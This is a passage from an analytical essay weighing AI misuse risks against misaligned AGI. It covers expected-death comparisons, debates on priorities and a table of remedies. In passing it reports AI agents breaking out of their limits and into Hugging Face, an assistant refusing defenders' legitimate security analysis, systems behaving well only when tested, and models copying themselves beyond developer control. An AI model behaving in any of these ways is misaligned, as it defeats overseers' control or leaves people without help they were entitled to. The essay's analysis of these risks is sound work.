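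The ranking is more informative than the percentages, but it also has problems. Another of the top five, "dangerous capabilities", covers harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents together, so the study can't fully separate misuse from misalignment. The 2030 deadline also makes misuse rank higher relative to misaligned AGI, because if AGI arrives after 2030, most of the danger from it would too. Saeri and colleagues add that the experts had not been tested as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

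The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by Bengio and colleagues, doesn't settle on a probability for either risk. It describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

### Working the comparison

Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, and the epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people. The additional 1.2 percentage points amount to 1,200 expected deaths a year, or 12,000 over ten years. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a roughly 1.5-in-a-million chance of extinction over the same ten years would mean as many expected deaths.

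The answer changes with the size of the epidemic. The middle row of the table uses the average implied by the bioterrorism model.

| Deaths in the epidemic | Additional expected deaths over ten years | Chance of extinction with the same expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,000 | 1.5 in a million |
| 1.4 million | 170,000 | 21 in a million |
| 100 million | 12 million | 1,500 in a million (0.15%) |

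If the risk of extinction from AI is spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% comes to about 0.05% a decade, or 4 million expected deaths. The experts' 3% comes to about 0.38% a decade, or 32 million. The superforecasters' estimate gives more than 300 times the figure for an epidemic that kills 100,000, and the experts' gives more than 2,500 times. If the epidemic kills 100 million, its expected deaths are three times those from extinction by the superforecasters' estimate, but less than half by the experts'.

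The last row favors the case for worrying about misuse, because the forecasters gave 1.5% for any epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and most of those would kill far fewer than 100 million. But even a few very large epidemics would cause most of the total deaths. If one epidemic in 100 killed 100 million people and the other 99 killed 100,000 each, the largest would cause 91% of the deaths. Extreme cases therefore matter most for reducing expected deaths from biological misuse.

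On these numbers, misaligned AGI is the larger risk unless its chance of causing extinction is very low or AI-enabled epidemics are likely to be enormous. Every epidemic size in the table is a larger risk than AGI if the chance of extinction this decade is one in a million, and a smaller risk if that chance is 1%.

### What the calculation hides

The table makes the estimates look more exact than they are. Lowering the estimated chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.01% removes more than 7 million expected deaths, but hardly anyone can tell by reflection alone which number better matches their belief. The epidemic forecasts are no more certain, since the middle half of one panel's forecasts spanned a factor of 200. Even if one risk is estimated to be ten times as large as another, it could easily be the smaller of the two.

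The risks from misuse and misaligned AGI aren't independent. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a much smarter system might trick a person into building and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, replied in the same report that making a virus takes so many exact steps that the attempt would probably fail. If Larsen is right, some deaths could be attributed to both risks, and adding the two totals would count them twice. Screening orders of synthetic DNA would reduce both risks. Rapid progress in AI would probably raise both, so expecting AGI soon is no reason to stop worrying about misuse.

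Extra money can do more good against a smaller risk than a larger one. Suppose misalignment does 100 times as much expected harm as biological misuse, but another $10 million would remove one part in 10,000 of the biological risk and only one part in 10 million of the misalignment risk. Spending the money on the biological risk would then prevent ten times as much expected harm. The Delphi panel thought practical precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe by a little under half for both weapons and misalignment, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask what the precautions would cost or whether they would work.

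### What the deaths so far can tell us

The five known attacks in which the attacker used a chatbot killed ten victims in a little over a year. An additional 1,200 expected deaths a year would be more than 100 times as many. Chatbots might also be causing or preventing a thousand suicides a year without anyone being able to detect it. The small number of known deaths doesn't establish that the forecasters have exaggerated or that the real damage is already visible.

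The record is too short to support that conclusion. ChatGPT has been public for about four years. If the yearly chance of an AI-enabled epidemic had been 1.5% throughout, there would still have been a 94% chance of seeing none. At 0.3%, the chance would have been 99%. Four years without an epidemic are likely at either rate, so they hardly help to decide between the two. At the usual 95% confidence level, they rule out only a yearly chance above about 53%.

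Rare, large events can also exceed everything before them, so the worst event on record is not an upper limit. Until September 2001, the deadliest terrorist attack in the United States was the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. The attacks of 11 September killed nearly 3,000, almost 18 times as many. The record is an even poorer guide to the risk of human extinction, because people can only look back on a history in which it hasn't happened.

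The institute's 2026 panel also made forecasts that will be easier to check, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and less often from a person deliberately using AI as a weapon. Such an event would provide some evidence about how well safeguards work, but little about the chance of extinction.

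### Should a tiny chance of a vast loss decide the matter?

Multiplying probabilities by deaths can lead to strange conclusions when the numbers are extreme. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If so, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. By this reasoning, a project with some connection to humanity's survival could outrank a hospital even if it had almost no chance of working.

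Bostrom had made fun of such reasoning himself in his short dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises Blaise Pascal a fantastic reward if he hands over his wallet. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it has a higher expected value than keeping the wallet.

One solution is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed a limit of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die on a given day, which such men don't worry about. But under any fixed limit, a large risk can be ignored if it is divided into small enough parts. If 1,000 laboratories each ran a one-in-20,000 risk of starting a pandemic, each could ignore its own risk, although the combined risk would be about 5%.

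Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) that this problem is hard to avoid. In their example, a person who is certain to save 1,000 people is offered a 99.9% chance of saving a million instead. That swap seems good, and so does the next one, for a slightly smaller chance of saving a billion. After enough swaps, the chance of saving anybody is almost zero. To avoid that result, the person must either refuse one of the swaps, giving up a vast gain to avoid a tiny loss of probability, or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse.

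Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution to this paradox, but it matters less for AGI than it may seem to, because most of the estimates above aren't tiny. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about one in 260, and people routinely insure against less likely losses. Anyone who accepts a figure like that can take the danger seriously without an unusual theory of probability. The paradox applies more to a single researcher or donor, whose own chance of preventing extinction might be one in many millions, and to anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is that small.

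### How much worse is extinction than a catastrophe with survivors?

The comparison so far treats extinction only as 8.2 billion deaths. The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was far worse. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years, so the second war would also prevent nearly all of human history.

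Whether Parfit was right depends largely on whether it is bad for people never to exist. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that morality is about making people happy, not about creating more people who will be happy. On this view, never being born deprives no one of anything. The second war would then be worse mainly because it kills the last 82 million people, a small addition to more than 8 billion deaths. But most people think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony, so the prospects of people who don't yet exist seem to count at least when those prospects are terrible.

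Other replies accept that future people matter but question how many there will be or how well they will live. If the future would contain more suffering than happiness, its loss is not a reason to fear extinction more. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, points out that people who think the present risk is very high can't easily also assume a very long future. If every century carried the same risk of extinction, removing all of this century's risk would be worth only as much as one more century of human life, whatever the size of the risk. Parfit's argument therefore works best if humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards, which may be true but needs a separate argument.

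If the survivors of Parfit's first war never rebuilt, that war might also be closer to the second than he supposed. Grey and Segerie mention an argument that humanity never recovering from such a collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. If that argument is right, a pandemic that killed most of humanity would still leave nearly all of the future intact, and on Parfit's view would be a far smaller loss than extinction.

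In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber presented Parfit's three outcomes to members of the public. Fewer than a quarter agreed with him about which difference was greater. Among those told to assume that survivors would build a very good future, about three-quarters agreed. The disagreement may therefore be more about what people expect the future to be like than about whether it matters.

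Parfit's argument also raises the importance of an outcome that the table leaves out. If a misaligned system took permanent control but killed nobody, there would be no deaths to count, but humanity might lose most of what Parfit valued. The AI Impacts question counts this outcome together with extinction, so its 5% can't be multiplied by 8.2 billion to get expected deaths. AGI could be the larger risk even without Parfit's argument. The table counts only people alive now, and with the tournament's estimates AGI still ranks above every epidemic except the very largest. His argument makes the most difference to people who think extinction is much less likely than the tournament's forecasters do.

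## Which should come first, and do the two compete?

A smaller risk may deserve attention first if people can do more about it. The argument over priorities became prominent on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. Hundreds of people, including leading researchers and heads of AI companies, signed it to urge the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a "global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war.

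### The case for misuse first

In a reply published the same day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help would probably be able to do whatever harm a rogue AI system might do, and much earlier. They also asked why anyone should expect society to cope with the risks of future systems if it won't do the hard work of dealing with the risks of present ones.

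Misuse by people will probably come before harm from misaligned AI, since a person supplies the intention and the AI then needs less ability of its own. But defences against people may not be enough against misaligned AI later, because many of them work only when the attacker is impatient, talkative or short of money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related argument that AI can destroy humanity only through human failings such as carelessness or malice, so it is enough to work on those. The paper replies that if every mistake in building an AI system counts as a human failing, the claim is true but useless, because nobody could tell which failings to correct without studying how AI might get out of control.

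Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the case for putting misuse first. In a December 2024 article for WIRED, they predicted that the dangers of the following year would come from human misuse, not AGI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can catch a fraudulent email when it arrives. They expect such defences to work against a misaligned system too.

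"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most "speculative" of the risks it discusses, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. It gives the example of the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. The example also supports studying misalignment now, because astronomers took those measurements without waiting for proof of danger.

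Brookings took a similar position in July 2025. It advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms and deal with existential risk later, because general intelligence still seemed remote. That advice depended on having plenty of time, which is harder to count on after the progress of 2026.

Lazar and colleagues were concerned about inequality and the loss of freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor add job losses and the decline of the free press. None of these writers was thinking mainly of shootings or suicides, so someone who puts deaths involving chatbots first can use their arguments but might not have their support for funding that work.

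### The case for misaligned AGI first

The 2023 statement didn't rank AI above pandemics or specify whether extinction would come from misuse or misalignment. Some of its later defenders make stronger claims. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and argues that this would make today's assurances about what AI can't do irrelevant. If this is right, alignment research has a deadline, and defences designed for today's attackers could be out of date soon after that. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, also stresses the urgency of alignment work.

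In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) proposes that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This argument doesn't depend on when misaligned AGI might arrive. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's managers had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers thought the risk was nearer one in 100. For a technology that might end the human species, Price suggests a very crude upper limit equal to the risk people accept in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights.

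The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 38,000 times that limit. The comparison is loose, since a flight lasts hours and the forecast covers most of a century, but even a large correction would leave a gap. But Price's rule only identifies which risks people should take seriously. An engineered pandemic also qualifies, so the rule can't be used to put AGI first, and Price wants researchers to work on short-term and long-term risks together.

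### Treating them as one problem

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023) that ranking the dangers of today's AI against those of AGI is a distraction, because doctors don't stop treating sepsis just because cancer kills more people. He didn't think language models were a route to superintelligence, but he wrote that unreliable AI could do serious damage if enough people and systems depended on it. In his view, power matters more than intelligence, since a fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He called today's models a "dress rehearsal" for systems that may be harder to control.

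In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), written between jobs at Google and Anthropic, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini places the risks on one spectrum, where each step requires a more capable model. Mass phishing requires little more than the models of 2025. Mass unemployment would require much better ones, and a single person obtaining a bioweapon or an AI system eliminating humanity would require better ones still. Carlini asks people who fear extinction to talk more about harms the public will take seriously, and everyone else to see extinction as one step beyond what already worries them. Transformer likewise warns about narrow AI without dismissing the risk from AGI.

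The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) already puts the risk of losing control of AI on the same research agenda as monitoring AI in use and responding to incidents.

OpenAI's record gives Marcus's idea some support. Employees saw warning signs about both the Tumbler Ridge attacker and the company's own agents, and in both cases the company did too little. An organisation that learns to act on one kind of warning may get better at acting on the other. But dealing with current harms is good preparation for AGI only if the problems are similar. Counsellors who improve a chatbot's replies to suicidal users learn little about controlling AGI, and a system that recognises tests could behave well in all of them. Treating current harms and misaligned AGI as one problem makes most sense for pathogens, cyberattacks and autonomous agents.

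### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Richards and colleagues warned in 2023 that focusing on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, researchers and the public from more pressing risks such as surveillance and disinformation. Their claim about the public is easy to test.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.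 Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the June rise could be due to chance. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in May, when those who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. Whatever they had read, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential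 ones.

This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people care less about present problems. Years of such headlines might have a different effect. The paper's examples of immediate harm are bias, misinformation, deepfake pornography and job losses, and don't include suicides or attacks. Hoes was suitably careful when she said in a University of Zurich press release that the discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim is simply untrue.

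Surveys don't measure what happens to budgets and laws. People can give both dangers a high score without choosing between them, but a minister with room for one AI bill has to choose what goes into it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same distinction between opinion and policy. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

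Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that concern about extinction distracts politicians from AI's present harms, and found little. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Organisations that work on AI ethics kept their funding. Risto Uuk, a co-author, has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. The examples show that legislators can deal with present harms while extinction is in the news, but not whether they would have done more otherwise. A better test would compare how governments and AI companies divided their safety budgets before and after 2023, but nobody seems to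 have published one.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, argue that talk of extinction hasn't produced lasting public pressure, and that concern about AI rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the lawsuits over suicides may do more to bring about regulation of advanced AI than warnings about extinction.

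Misuse also falls on both sides of the choice between "present harm" and "extinction". *Catastrophic AI misuse*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks bioweapons as the most concerning of the new weapons AI could create. *Overview of transformative AI misuse risks* warns that people could use even perfectly aligned AI to cause an existential catastrophe. Money raised out of fear of extinction can therefore go towards preventing bioterrorism. If any work loses funding, it is more likely to be the prevention of suicide and ordinary violence.

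### Can alignment make misuse worse?

Preventing misalignment and preventing misuse may conflict more directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some of the techniques that make AI systems do what people want also make them better tools for people who want to do harm.

The most common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, illustrates the argument. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the model to produce answers that this program scores highly. The trained model follows instructions predictably. Without such training, a model might know a great deal, but nobody, including a would-be killer, could rely on it to carry out a long plan. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in a 2022 paper that their variant of the technique would make it easier to train "pernicious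 systems".

The same technique can also teach a model to refuse, which considerably weakens the trade-off for users of commercial chatbots. But refusals are easier to remove than usefulness. The trade-off is therefore strongest for anyone who controls the training, such as a person with an open-weight model, a thief who has stolen one from a company, or a dictator who can command a model's developers.

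Whether the two conflict depends largely on whose wishes the system follows. If it is aligned only with its user, other people have no protection from that user. If it is aligned with everyone its actions affect, the conflict disappears in theory because it would refuse to hurt any of them, but in practice somebody could retrain it. The suicide cases show a different problem with serving the user, since what a desperate person asks for may be against their own interests.

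Preventing misuse and preventing misaligned AGI are hardest to reconcile when it comes to corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or change its goals. Researchers who fear misaligned AGI want this because it lets developers fix their mistakes. But a system that accepts correction from whoever is in charge will also accept it from a criminal who takes control of it. A system that firmly resists misuse might also resist its developers when they try to correct a mistake. Refusal training can't fully resolve this, because the system would have to judge who has the right to correct it.

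Some safety work avoids the trade-off by reducing the risks of both misuse and misalignment. For example, a model is safer on both counts if it won't break into another company's computers, no matter who asks or how stuck it is on a task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also recommend research on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile input.

The matter has been described as "necessarily speculative", and there is little reason to think that less alignment research would make the world safer from misuse. Companies will train their models to follow instructions anyway, since customers pay for that, so cuts would mostly remove the research that customers don't pay for.

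### Which remedies help with which danger?

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Remedy | Attacks by people | Suicide | Misaligned AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Some help | Some help | Some help |
| Outside testing | Most help with pathogens and hacking | Some help | Helps unless the system hides its behaviour |
| Security of model weights | Helps against capable attackers | Almost none | Helps |
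| Screening of DNA orders | Large help, for pathogens only | None | Closes one route |
| Crisis support | Some help | Large help | None |
| Limits on gun access | Large help with shootings | Large help | None |
| Slower development | Little help with guns, more with pathogens | Little | Large help if people use the time |

An **incident reporting** rule would require companies to tell a regulator about serious cases. Narayanan and Kapoor see a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI. The public AI Incident Database depends on news stories, and journalists have learned about attackers' chats mostly from prosecutors, lawsuits and leaks. The same rule could cover both a user who plans a massacre and an agent that escapes from a test. Under such a rule, a regulator might have learned in late May 2026 that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet, weeks before they broke into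 Hugging Face.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung include outside testing, in which independent specialists examine a model before release, among the measures that plausibly reduce both risks. One round of testing could cover what a model tells a novice about viruses, how it responds to a suicidal teenager and whether it respects limits on its access, although each test needs different experts. Testers also need the right to publish their findings, which they have not always had at OpenAI or Anthropic.

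**Securing model weights** means protecting the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals them has as much power over the copy as its developer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the US National Security Agency, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. Better security would also make it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control.

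Screening of DNA orders works the same way whether a person, a chatbot or a misaligned system designed the sequence. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening because it would help even if AI contributed nothing to the danger. Nearly all sellers would have to take part, or an attacker could buy from one that doesn't.

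Crisis support has reasonably good evidence behind it. In 2018 Barbara Stanley and colleagues studied suicidal patients at American veterans' emergency departments. Those who received a written safety plan and follow-up calls showed 45% less suicidal behaviour over the next six months than those who received usual care. The patients weren't randomly assigned, so the true effect may be smaller. Many mass shooters were also suicidal, so such support might also prevent some attacks.

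**Limits on gun access** can work even when nobody knows who is dangerous. In 2006 the Israeli army stopped letting many soldiers take their rifles home at weekends. Gad Lubin and colleagues reported in 2010 that the suicide rate among young soldiers then fell by 40%, mostly because fewer died at weekends. Such limits wouldn't prevent an attack with a pathogen, and as the Tumbler Ridge attack showed, taking some guns away doesn't stop every shooter.

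Slower AI development would give researchers more time to align new systems and regulators more time to prepare. It would also ease the competition that tempts companies to cut corners. But it would do almost nothing to stop a gunman from getting answers that existing models can already give. Kapoor and Narayanan object that limits on releasing powerful models delay their spread by only a few months, and that enforcing them for longer would require ever more control over companies and researchers. They accept that even a short delay could help defenders prepare.

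### Where the remedies get in each other's way

A chatbot could judge much better whether a question about crowds is dangerous if it could read the user's emails and search history. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this would break a basic rule of computer security, which is to give each program only the access it needs. It would also create a valuable target for thieves and give an AI system more of the information and reach that people who fear misalignment want to limit.

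Governments could misuse the same monitoring, since a system that reads everyone's conversations to find potential gunmen could find political opponents just as easily. Carlini worries that AI will make surveillance cheap by replacing human watchers, who are expensive and sometimes refuse to do the work or leak it to the press. Errors may not stop those in power from using it either. He recalls that Google reported a father to the police after its automatic scanning flagged photographs of his child that were meant for a doctor.

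Refusals can also hinder the people who deal with misaligned systems. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the agents' attack in July 2026, an AI assistant refused to help because the commands they needed to analyse looked like an attack. According to Forkast, the team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Milner and Weinberger work for a security company, but the case is a good example for their argument, in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have*, that verified defenders need different rules.

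An open-weight model, which no developer can stop a criminal from using, helped defenders against an attack by closed models. Open release also prevents a few companies from holding all the power, and it keeps one flaw from affecting every product built on the same model. If everything stays closed, whoever controls the best systems becomes the greatest misuse risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are unsure which effect is larger.

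Part of the answer may be to restrict particular abilities and leave most models open. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) defend such targeted limits, including control over who can use certain models. Developers could withhold hazardous biological knowledge and release the rest. That would not work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge.

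### Urgent and important

A problem is important if the outcome would be very bad, and urgent if waiting makes it much harder to prevent. Lazar and colleagues treat misuse as more urgent largely because its harm arrives sooner. But a distant harm can be urgent if prevention takes a long time. Suppose AGI arrives in 2036 and making it safe takes eight years. The work then has to start by 2028, even if little harm is visible that year. If AGI arrives in 2050, the same work could wait until 2042.

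Suicide prevention is urgent in a different way from alignment research. If a company improves its chatbot a year late, some people die who might have lived, but the company can still help everyone who comes afterwards. A year's delay in alignment research might make no difference, or it might leave too little time to solve alignment.

People can agree on all of this and still choose differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three officials each have $10 million and agree on what it could buy:

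- better crisis support, which would prevent 200 suicides over ten years
- DNA screening, which would cut the chance of an epidemic that kills 1.4 million people by one in 10,000, or 140 expected deaths
- alignment research, which would cut the chance of extinction by one in 100 million, or 82 expected deaths

An official who wants to save the most lives in expectation chooses crisis support. One who believes a government's first duty is to prevent disasters that would overwhelm hospitals might choose screening. One who counts the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct chooses alignment research. These officials already agree about the data, so more of it would not settle their disagreement.

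Unusual values could change the order again. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, includes one that extinction through AI would be less bad than extinction through a pathogen, because AI might leave something meaningful behind and a pathogen would not. Someone who accepts this argument could put biological risk first without disagreeing about the probabilities.

The officials might also disagree about which methods are acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. An official who agrees with them could fund alignment research and still oppose a law requiring a licence to train a large model. One who thinks the danger of extinction overrides that principle would support both.

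Which danger to put first matters more for governments and large donors, who can move money between problems, than for most individuals. A psychiatrist and a machine-learning researcher with the same beliefs about the risks should probably work on different dangers, because neither could do the other's job well.
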